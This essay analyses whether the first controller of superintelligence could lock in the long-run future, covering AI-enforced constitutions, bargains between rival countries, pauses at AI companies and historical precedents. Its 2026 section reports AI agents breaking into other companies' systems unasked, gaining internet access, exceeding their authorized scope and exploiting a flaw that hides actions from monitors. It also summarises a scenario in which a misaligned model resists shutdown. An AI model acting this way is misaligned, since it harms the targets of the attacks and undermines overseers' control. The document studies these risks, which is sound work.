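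## Why the first settlement might last

The starting distribution of power settles the long-run outcome only if the first controller's choices last. In 1811 Napoleon, his relatives and his allies ruled most of continental Europe, but by May 1814 he was in exile on Elba. Someone who had correctly predicted in 1811 how he would use his power would still have known little about Europe's next hundred years. Similarly, a controller of superintelligence could do exactly what observers expected and then lose power to people who undid it all.

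### Lock-in without a frozen society

In Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky uses "lock-in" for a world in which the same rulers, religions or ideologies stay in place indefinitely, perhaps for billions of years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines it more broadly, as an event before which there is notable uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and after which only a much smaller set of possibilities still has more than a trivial chance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans do.)

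This definition concerns which long-run outcomes remain possible, so society can keep changing after lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gives the example of the United States or China coming to dominate the world after aligned superintelligence is created. Either country's system of government might then change dramatically over time, but its victory could still have ruled out many outcomes that the other's would have allowed. He thinks lock-in can also occur when rulers could change society at any time but never want to, and some of the cases that worry him most are of this kind.

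Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also define a "global value lock-in", after which everyone with power holds values from a much smaller set than before and is very unlikely to adopt others. This definition fits the 2021 claim best, because a change of ruler would make little difference if every possible successor wanted the same things. MacAskill accepts that no sharp line separates lock-in from ordinary path dependence. Anyone who predicts lock-in should therefore say how much uncertainty it would remove, for instance as a share of variance.

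### An AI that upholds a constitution

Suppose one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. In Forethought's summary of the mechanism that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose, it would take four steps:

1. Engineers train an AI to understand the constitution, however complicated it is, and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. They give the AI the means of enforcement. It could run the country itself. Or they could build every military and police robot to obey the constitution, consult the AI about unclear cases, and stop anyone from making robots that wouldn't obey.
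3. They store copies of the AI's weights in many places, so that no single fire or bomb can destroy them all.
4. As other AIs do the daily work of government, they learn and change. Officials reload the original AI to check that these systems still uphold the constitution.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court. But a constitution that lasts can also preserve an injustice. In 1860, 15 of the 33 American states allowed slavery, and a constitutional amendment needed the approval of three-quarters of the states, so the slave states could have blocked abolition indefinitely. Abolition came only after a civil war, which robots enforcing the constitution would have prevented.

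This depends on building the original AI correctly. The original can detect when a later system has drifted from it, but it can't detect a mistake its makers built into it. If they trained it slightly wrong, the checks would preserve the error just as they would have preserved the constitution. A secret loyalty in the original would also pass every inspection. If alignment failed badly, the settlement might still last, but it would reflect the AI's goals rather than the controller's.

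The original would also need to learn a lot before it could judge a dispute centuries later, and whoever briefed it could influence its ruling. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest waking several copies, briefing each one differently and letting them discuss the answer. This would help counter a biased briefing, but it wouldn't correct a blind spot that all the copies shared. A very cautious government could also ban any reasoning that made its AIs change their minds. That might protect the constitution but end progress in philosophy.

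Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. But they mainly argue that this is feasible and say much less about whether anyone would want to do it, so their argument doesn't show that lock-in is likely.

Two countries could bind each other in a similar way if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would uphold a treaty. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, such agreements could remain in force even if both sides came to regret them. For example, the countries might divide the asteroids between them and be unable to change the division a century later, even if both preferred a different one. A single country could also irrevocably commit to retaliating against an attack with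 weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation would hurt it too.

### What used to bring change

Death has always limited how long a ruler can impose their values. In an example from Forethought's essay, Stalin uploads his mind to a computer in the 1950s or trains an AI to imitate him closely. He could then live indefinitely and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing could have a similar effect, and would also give rulers a selfish reason to hold on to power, because they would live to benefit from it.

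Dictatorships usually survive the death of a dictator in office, at least in the short term. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) describes research by political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor on all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of the cases, the regime was still in place through the following year. These rulers had held power for 16 years on average, compared with seven for autocrats who left in other ways, according to Good Authority. That gave many of them time to build a system that could run without them.

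A regime can outlast its ruler's policies. Stalin's party ruled for another 38 years after he died, but his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced him within three. Making a ruler immortal might therefore do more to preserve the ruler's values than the regime, and values matter most for how people use superintelligence.

Rulers who did die could design their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens designed to be loyal. The same technology could entrench values without a dictator, if most parents wanted children who would never question prevailing morals. Adults could also alter their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, might choose to keep believing whatever the evidence.

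Outside competition is another source of change that could disappear. A world government would have no neighbours to invade it, outperform it or offer its citizens somewhere better to live. New inventions would stop upsetting the political order once people had made all the important ones. Better forecasting and stronger infrastructure would protect a government from droughts, epidemics and its own mistakes.

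If several powers remained, territory that was easy to defend could still preserve the first division of resources. MacAskill thinks this might apply to star systems. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the groups that were strongest when settlement began would keep most of the resources indefinitely, and if a government auctioned the stars, the richest bidders would. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it, so the division might come soon after an intelligence explosion. The 2021 post treats an outcome with several powers as an exception because it would be harder to predict, but with strong defences such an outcome could last as long as a world government.

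Distance would make it hard to govern these settlements from Earth. A colony 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for an answer to a question. A government that wanted its constitution to apply there would have to send the AI that enforces it on the first spacecraft, and could not correct that AI quickly if something went wrong.

These mechanisms are the basis for MacAskill's estimate that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. The estimate is his judgement, not the output of a model, and it is consistent with very different expectations. One person might think there is a one-in-three chance of a lock-in that settles everything, leaving later generations nothing important to decide, and that otherwise nothing will be settled. Another might be certain that this century's events will settle a third of the variance and leave the rest open.

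### Turning ten years into ten thousand

A controller doesn't need all these technologies on the day it wins, because it can use ten secure years to prepare for the next 20, and those 20 to prepare for another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After ten such periods, each twice as long as the last, the controller would have ruled for 10,230 years.

Whether this works depends on how the risk of losing power changes. If *r₁* is the risk in the first period, *r₂* the risk in the second if the controller survives the first, and so on, then

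chance of never losing power = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

If the risk of the first settlement being overturned starts at 20% and halves each period, its chance of lasting indefinitely is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 and so on, or about 65%. Later factors soon get so close to 1 that they barely change the result.

| Risk of losing power in each period | Still in power after 3 periods | After 10 periods | Forever |
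|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, then halving | 68% | 65% | 65% |
| 50%, then halving | 33% | 29% | 29% |
| 20%, 17%, 14%, 12.5% and so on (1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 1/8 …) | 57% | 29% | 0% |
| 20% every time | 51% | 11% | 0% |

The third row shows that if the risk falls too slowly, the small chances of losing power still add up to near certainty eventually. The length of the periods also matters. If each period is twice as long as the last, a constant 20% risk per period means the yearly risk roughly halves each time. In the first row, the yearly risk would have to fall to about a quarter of its previous level with each new period, which would be hard for any government to achieve.

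An intelligence explosion might also make the first period unusually dangerous by producing new weapons and very persuasive new ideologies before the controller had defences against them. If that raised the initial risk to 50%, the chance of lasting forever would drop to 29%, even if the risk halved in each later period. MacAskill expects these dangers to push rulers toward entrenchment, because widespread surveillance that protected people from home-made biological weapons would also protect the government from its opponents.

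### The record of past regimes

Some evidence suggests that an individual ruler's risk of being ousted falls over time. Frantz said in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) that the early years of a personal dictatorship can be unstable because the ruler may not yet have purged rivals or made a coup difficult. After 20 years in office, such rulers most commonly leave power by dying.

Some of this fall may only reflect which rulers survive, rather than survivors becoming more secure. Suppose half of all regimes have a 40% risk of falling each decade and the other half have none. The average risk is 20% in the first decade, 15% in the second and about 11% in the third. No regime has become safer, but the average falls because fragile regimes make up a smaller share of those that remain.

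Studies over longer periods give the entrenchment argument less support. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. At that rate, a reign has about one chance in a thousand of lasting a century. Arbesman (2011) found in *The Life-Spans of Empires* that an empire's risk of collapse also did not depend on its age, based on more than three thousand years of data.

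Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that premodern states' risk of collapse rose steeply for about two centuries after they formed and then levelled off. The data covered 324 states over five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few as possible causes. Their findings differ from Arbesman's about the early centuries, but neither shows a risk that keeps falling.

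All these rulers and states had mortal leaders, human soldiers and foreign rivals. MacAskill argues that past upheaval doesn't have to continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and still comes to rest in one slot. That is a fair reason not to apply the emperors' half-life to a government run by AI. But then the case for permanence has to rest on technology that nobody has built, and it gets little help from history. (Some arrangements do last without any of this technology, such as the permanent seats on the UN Security Council, which still belong to the main victors of 1945.)

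Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it changes and decays. Storing an unchanged original would answer part of this objection, since later systems could return to it, but the world could still change until the original's instructions no longer made sense. Hanson also thinks that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. The settlement therefore wouldn't last forever, though a billion years would be more than enough for the 2021 claim.

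### Controllers who leave the future open

Some people who gain control might not want a permanent settlement. A dictator could later give up power or spend years reconsidering how to use it. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill saying that openly removing the risk of value lock-in would be better than locking in open-minded values. If everyone could see that nobody would lock in the world's values, people would have less reason to race to do it first.

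A controller with good intentions may feel that leaving the future open is reckless. A democratic government and a fascist one might each fear that the other side would take over in a hundred years, and each could see permanent rule as self-defence. A controller would give up the chance to rule permanently only if it trusted its successors, or at least the process for choosing them.

Repeated extension can also help people who want more time to think. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill imagines that the country leading in AI invites representatives of every other country to spend a month writing a constitution for the world. They might decide that a month is too short and adopt a temporary constitution for a year, then extend it if they still need time. A group that would never agree at the outset to reflect for a century could end up doing so through a series of short extensions.

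Hanson worries that any central power strong enough to hold back competition during a long period of reflection could make itself permanent. If a government extended a temporary constitution for the tenth time, outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was thinking carefully or never intended to give up power. It would help if the constitution expired unless several independent groups agreed to renew it, and if those groups kept enough power of their own to refuse.

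### Lock-in long after the explosion

MacAskill expects the relevant technologies to arrive over years or decades once AGI exists, so the first controller may have to survive without them until then. Suppose a fast takeoff ends with one government in charge, but reliable enforcement of a constitution takes another 30 years to develop. If the government has a 20% risk of losing power each decade, it has only about a 51% chance of still being in charge when the technology is ready. Otherwise, somebody else would decide whether to lock anything in, and what.

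Even a government that lasted the full 30 years could have different leaders and different aims by then. If the United States controlled the superintelligence and kept its normal election schedule, it would hold at least seven presidential elections before anyone could make the settlement permanent.

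## Which decisions must come early and which can be made later

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that some problems can be left to aligned superintelligence, which would be far better than people at solving them. But it argues that waiting is a mistake if a problem arrives before AI can help with it, or if the chance to act ends before then.

### What can wait and what can't

The search for new drugs can mostly be left to future AI, but it could make sense to start reforming drug trials now. Suppose researchers find one promising compound a year without AI until 2030, when AI starts finding 100 a year. Four years of work without AI would add four compounds, which the AI could find in about two weeks. The early work might still save people who fall ill before 2030, but it would make almost no difference to medicine after that. Doctors would still have to test each compound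 on people, which takes years, and regulators would need a long time to change that process.

Who holds power must be decided early. Elections and searches for a new chief executive usually take longer than a fast takeoff would, so the people in charge when it starts will probably still be in charge when it ends. If one of them uses AI to seize control of a country, nobody else can use a later, stronger AI to undo it, because the same person will control that AI too. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger could come earlier than a takeover by misaligned AI, since it would be easier for an AI to help someone who already has power than to take over starting with none.

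AI researchers have influence only while companies need them, as OpenAI did during the dispute over Sam Altman. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers use this influence soon, by forming a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refusing to work for any company or government that crosses certain lines. Employees may have begun to organize in a similar way. In August 2026 Kokotajlo told the legal affairs site Lawfare that about 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition for the government to be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

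Space is a harder case because the chance to shape the rules comes long before the problem does. A country that is briefly ahead can use its lead to gain territory, as Russia did between the mid-1500s and 1900, when it expanded about 50-fold, partly because it had better weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on space by around 2027, and the last comparable one has lasted almost 60 years with little change. A rule that governments adopt now could therefore still apply when the first probes are ready to leave for other stars.

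An early rule can leave open who gets what. Governments could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system without wide approval, which would leave time to consult superintelligence first. They could also write a rule that takes effect only when an intelligence explosion has begun, or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

The 1% trigger would need a careful definition. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, put the space economy at about $613 billion in 2024, which is already more than 0.5% of world output. But most of that is satellite services and equipment for people on Earth. If a treaty counted only mines and factories in space, the rule might take effect only after one country had already pulled ahead.

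### A bargain before anyone has won

The US and China might agree that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits, but they can make this kind of deal only while they don't know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both could want it, because a country would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources more than a 20% chance of having all of them.

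That depends on how much extra resources matter to a country that already has plenty. One simple assumption is that their value, or utility, grows with the square root of the amount, so four times the resources are worth only twice as much. If everything is worth 1, then

a sure 20% = √0.2 ≈ 0.45

a 20% chance of everything = 0.2 × √1 = 0.20

On this assumption, the guarantee is worth more than twice as much as the gamble. If utility is instead linear, meaning that each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, both are worth 0.20 and the country has no reason to prefer the guarantee. A leader who wants as many galaxies as possible might think this way. But even such a leader could want a deal if racing were itself dangerous. A 10% chance that the race destroys everything would reduce the gamble's value from 0.20 to 0.18.

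If a country's utility is the square root of its share of the world's resources, the smallest share it should accept is the square of its chance of winning. A country with a 20% chance would accept any share above 4%, and a rival with an 80% chance would accept any share above 64%. The two can divide the remaining 32% so that both gain.

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Range of shares for the follower |
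|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% to 75% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% to 36% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.3% to 10% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% to 2% |

As the lead becomes obvious, the most the follower can hope for shrinks toward nothing. The same thing can happen inside a country. Almost everyone in the US might agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government, but people who come to expect that power will have more and more reason to object to that limit.

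Even if neither rival is sure who will win, they may be unable to reach a deal if they disagree about the odds. Suppose the leader thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and the follower thinks its own chance is 50%. The leader will demand a share of at least 81% and the follower a share of at least 25%, which adds up to 106%, so no deal is possible.

The bigger problem is that the winner may not keep its promise. Giving away the promised 20% would leave the winner with 80% of everything, which is worth about 0.89 on the square-root assumption. Breaking the promise would be worth 1, and the loser may be too weak to do anything about it. But that gain is small enough that if breaking the promise brought more than about an 11% chance of losing everything, for example because the army might mutiny, the winner would do better to keep it.

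The follower doesn't need to be certain that the winner will keep its promise either. If the follower gives up the race in return for a promised 20%, the deal is worth 0.45 times the chance that the winner keeps its promise. This is more than 0.20 as long as that chance is above about 45%.

Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests ways to make promises more credible. An aligned AI could enforce them, as it could a constitution or a treaty. Accurate lie detectors could show that leaders mean what they say, but not whether their successors will keep the promise. Forethought thinks even "dubiously enforceable promises" might help. For example, if Congress wrote commitments to other countries into law, an American government would be somewhat more likely to honour them. Spreading data centres and chip factories across several countries could also help, since a follower with its own hardware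 is harder to cheat.

Stronger commitments can also be dangerous. In traditional game theory, a negotiator should commit to something crazy before the opponent does, because the opponent's best response is then to give in. If both sides built AIs that could never back down, and both tried this, they might get the war each had threatened.

### Decisions during the explosion

Pausing is the simplest decision to make late. The head of a company can order a pause in a day, as can a government with the necessary legal powers, but competition makes pausing hard. If the leader stops and the follower keeps working, each day of the pause takes about a day off the lead, and the median lead between top models has been only about seven weeks. According to a report that Fudan University summarizes, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. For a pause to be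 useful, laboratories in several countries would need to stop together, with effective checks on whether they had.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would like the leading country or coalition to build a long lead so that it can slow down at the most dangerous moment without being overtaken. The others might agree to let it keep that lead if it credibly promised to share power and wealth with them. This is the same bargain described earlier, and it has the same weakness.

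Even a joint pause can make the next stage more abrupt. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. If factories kept making chips through a year-long pause in AI research, the research would resume with 2.5 times the computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider starting the explosion earlier. Faster algorithmic progress now would leave fewer improvements to find later, so the software loop would reach the limits of its chips sooner. The explosion might then have a less extreme peak, but people would have less time to prepare before it began.

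Whoever holds a model's weights can also share access to the model as a safeguard against coups, but other groups need computers that can run it and enough security to prevent theft. If they only rent access, the owner can cut them off during a dispute. If they receive the weights, the owner can't take them back after discovering that someone is using the model to design a biological weapon.

Leaders could also ask AI for advice at any point in the explosion, but doing so may depend on years of preparation. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, American and British officials working in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. A government could reform its purchasing rules, train its staff and prepare secure systems beforehand. If it waited, officials might spend the most important months trying to get access. Even with access, leaders might choose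 an AI that agreed with them, as they might with human advisers.

A verified agreement between governments would be more powerful but much harder to arrange. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Forethought's list of ideas includes having countries cap technological and economic growth at perhaps five times the 2023 rate, or call a constitutional convention of 1,000 people once AI reaches a certain level.

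Forethought also proposes a norm against a "first strike" intelligence explosion. No company or country could start one unless most other countries agreed or somebody else had already started. The second exception is risky because a false report that China had started would allow the US to start, which would then allow China to start too.

All these agreements need a way to detect cheating. Countries would have to watch one another's data centres closely enough to notice secret research, and Forethought called the details a "big open problem" in 2024. To negotiate, two governments could each give an AI access to its own military secrets, let the two AIs bargain in private, and then erase everything except the final agreement. But both sides would have to trust the machines, and inspectors would need to install much of their equipment before the crisis.

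A rival could also try to stop the explosion by force. If one country tried to dominate the world with AI, others could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training, attack the power supply of its data centres or eventually bomb them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that the fear of such attacks would discourage any country from trying. The paper calls this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction". A weaker country with good hackers or missiles could then influence the outcome even late in the explosion.

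The comparison with nuclear deterrence has problems. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but an intelligence explosion in an existing data centre might look like normal operation. The leader could also spread its research over many sites. If a saboteur had an independent 90% chance of stopping each of ten sites, it would have only about a 35% chance of stopping them all. Sabotage would also become less likely to work as the leader's AI got better at defence, so a nervous rival would have a reason to strike early on weak evidence.

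Deterrence can also fail catastrophically. President Kennedy put the risk that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to war at between one in three and even. At one in three, two such crises would carry a 56% chance of at least one war. Still, a threat can influence a leader even if it isn't certain to work. A country that might lose its best data centres to sabotage could prefer to admit inspectors, so the threat of sabotage may be most useful as a reason to negotiate.

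### The choice in *AI 2027* and the plan in *AI 2040*

*AI 2027* has two endings, which diverge after AI has already taken over most of the research at a fictional company called OpenBrain. When evidence appears that the company's best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, a small committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending they do, and AI later kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and humans keep control of its successors.

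The two versions of the story have the same distribution of power when they diverge. That distribution determines who sits on the committee but not how they vote. If the committee were equally likely to vote either way, someone who knew exactly who held power could still give each ending only a 50% chance.

Scenarios show what their authors find plausible, and a scenario with two endings isn't evidence that the two are equally likely. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They then wrote the other ending, which they found harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a bad position.

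The slowdown also depends on assumptions about the starting position. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals that are each only a month behind, and considers what happens if Agent-4 resists shutdown. With a one-month lead, a committee that wanted three months to investigate would need its rivals to stop too. So whether the committee could decide later would depend on how large its lead was at the start.

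The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since written a scenario in which governments decide before the explosion. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries develop AI gradually, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, its principles include total transparency about AI research and a ban on rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research.

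Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that would let each country take its time without fearing that the other was cutting corners. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing, calls joint regulation its linchpin in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most of the rest of the plan depends on this deal.

In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. AI is then the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the winner carries out whatever policy they campaigned on. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately optimistic about the government. He also expects superintelligence before 2030 if nobody intervenes. If he is right, an agreement that waited for the next president could come too late.

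In what Kokotajlo calls "scenario scrutiny", someone with a plan writes out year by year how it would work, and often finds a problem that a summary would have hidden. He has found a possible problem in his own plan, which is that almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks the US would be more likely to get a deal if it regulated its own companies first. *How to pace the US frontier*, a later post from the AI Futures Project, explores that order.

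### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 were a small real-world test of whether people will slow down late. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The next month, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said that the pause in training models for release lasted two weeks and that it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

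| Decision | Trigger | Length | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | 2 weeks, and longer for the largest run | OpenAI |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training and outside cyber tests, August | Followed break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | OpenAI |
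| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Planned October release called off | OpenAI |
| Anthropic delays its next model's main training run, November | No incident, according to the company | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic |

The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which followed internal safety tests. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the September pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before training resumed, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, another evaluation group, had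 separately found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the repairs.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed public case for slowing down. He said he changed his mind in September for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought that delaying critically powerful AI by a year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time well.

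Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic countries to coordinate on safety and speed, and the US to seek agreements with China, but he did not propose a halt. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he also suggested checkpoints at which a company would have to show that a model was safe before developing it further or releasing it. Companies might need limited exemptions from competition law to discuss such limits with one another.

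Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and by November Amodei wanted legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes laws on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, the overall pace of AI and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. On 30 November Anthropic adopted its own speed limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build the next ones, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models and said it would extend the delay to its next training run if its security wasn't good enough by January.

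Requiring each new model to wait a fixed time before helping to build its successor has little effect while each generation takes months to build, but it would matter more in an intelligence explosion. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, however fast research became, and a 90-day wait would allow about four. Older models could keep working during the wait, so neither rule would stop progress completely.

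These decisions suggest that people can change course after AI has started to speed up its own development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that the company's latest safety policy had abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Anyone predicting Anthropic's behaviour from that policy would probably not have expected the November delay. OpenAI's leaders also stopped training in response to break-ins they hadn't planned for. The two rivals reacted in broadly similar ways, so the incidents may have mattered more than who was in charge.

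But the leaders of two companies made every decision in the table, and could do so only because they already controlled the models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive called for slowing it down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would burden new companies more than established ones. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If these critics are right, a late decision to slow down could strengthen whoever was ahead when the slowdown began.

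The pauses were also small compared with what Amodei had hoped to gain. The six-week delay was less than an eighth of a year, and METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that pace, a company could make the progress that would take six weeks without AI's help in a little over three weeks. A full six-week halt would still have used up most of a seven-week lead, but Anthropic delayed only one stage of its work.

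None of the pauses moved control of a model from one organization to another. Embedded evaluators could have reduced the companies' control a little, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Even with full access, evaluators would only check and report, and the company would still decide whether to stop.

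## What history and simulated crises show

No intelligence explosion has run its course, so people can test only indirectly whether the starting distribution of power determines the outcome. A good test would compare several cases that began with similar distributions of power and had outcomes anyone could check. If the outcomes differed greatly, the starting distribution can't have determined much about them. The test would also need forecasts written in advance, because almost any outcome can look inevitable in hindsight.

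No existing evidence meets all of these conditions. Historical outcomes are real, but each happened only once, and writers tend to pick the cases that suit them. Organizers can replay a simulated crisis from the same starting point, but they also help decide how it ends. Researchers have scored long-range political forecasts against real events, but nobody made those forecasts during anything like a fast takeoff.

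### Four years with the only atomic bombs

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander compares superintelligence to an atomic monopoly. He argues that if America has nuclear weapons and is willing to use them, and Russia has none, America automatically wins every conflict. The American monopoly lasted from July 1945, when the United States tested its first bomb, to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. In those four years, communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost 11 months. The United States and its allies overcame the blockade by flying in supplies, without using nuclear weapons.

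One reason is that the arsenal was tiny. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. Only about 30 aircraft could drop them, and a team of roughly 40 people needed two days to assemble each bomb.

Even a larger arsenal might not have been enough. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. But they did not expect it to force a Soviet surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. By this assessment, the monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, even in its last months.

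Some Americans wanted to use the lead while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would let no country outside its firm alliances have atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's ability to make them. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union. Alexander thinks this logic was sound and that Americans held back because they "weren't psychos". Moral objections mattered, and President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950. But a president without those objections would have faced the problem that Harmon's committee described. By the time the United States had enough bombs to do great damage, the Soviet Union had almost finished its own bomb.

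The United States also tried to replace its monopoly with a permanent agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production and inspect member countries, and no government could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet cooperation.

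Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Stalin also had reason to think he could catch up. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

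In July 1949 the CIA named mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one less than two months later. By July, Soviet engineers had built nearly everything they needed, so the end of the American nuclear monopoly was largely determined, and Stalin could predict it even though Truman's advisers couldn't.

### A veto that outlasted its holders' strength

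The UN Charter, signed in San Francisco in June 1945, gave the main victors of the war a much more durable privilege. China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States received permanent seats on the Security Council, and each could veto any decision that wasn't procedural. Smaller countries objected, but an Australian proposal to narrow the veto lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Senator Tom Connally, a US delegate, told the others that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but that they would also have torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his copy of the draft.

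The UN Security Council still has five permanent seats. It grew from 11 members to 15 in 1965, but all four new seats went to temporary members. Britain and France kept their vetoes even after losing their empires. India, now the most populous country in the world, still has no permanent seat.

The rules for changing the Charter explain much of this. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of the five can block any proposal to remove its own privileges. The founders expected the Charter to be reconsidered, and they required the General Assembly to consider calling a review conference by its tenth annual session. The Assembly considered it in 1955, but the conference has never met.

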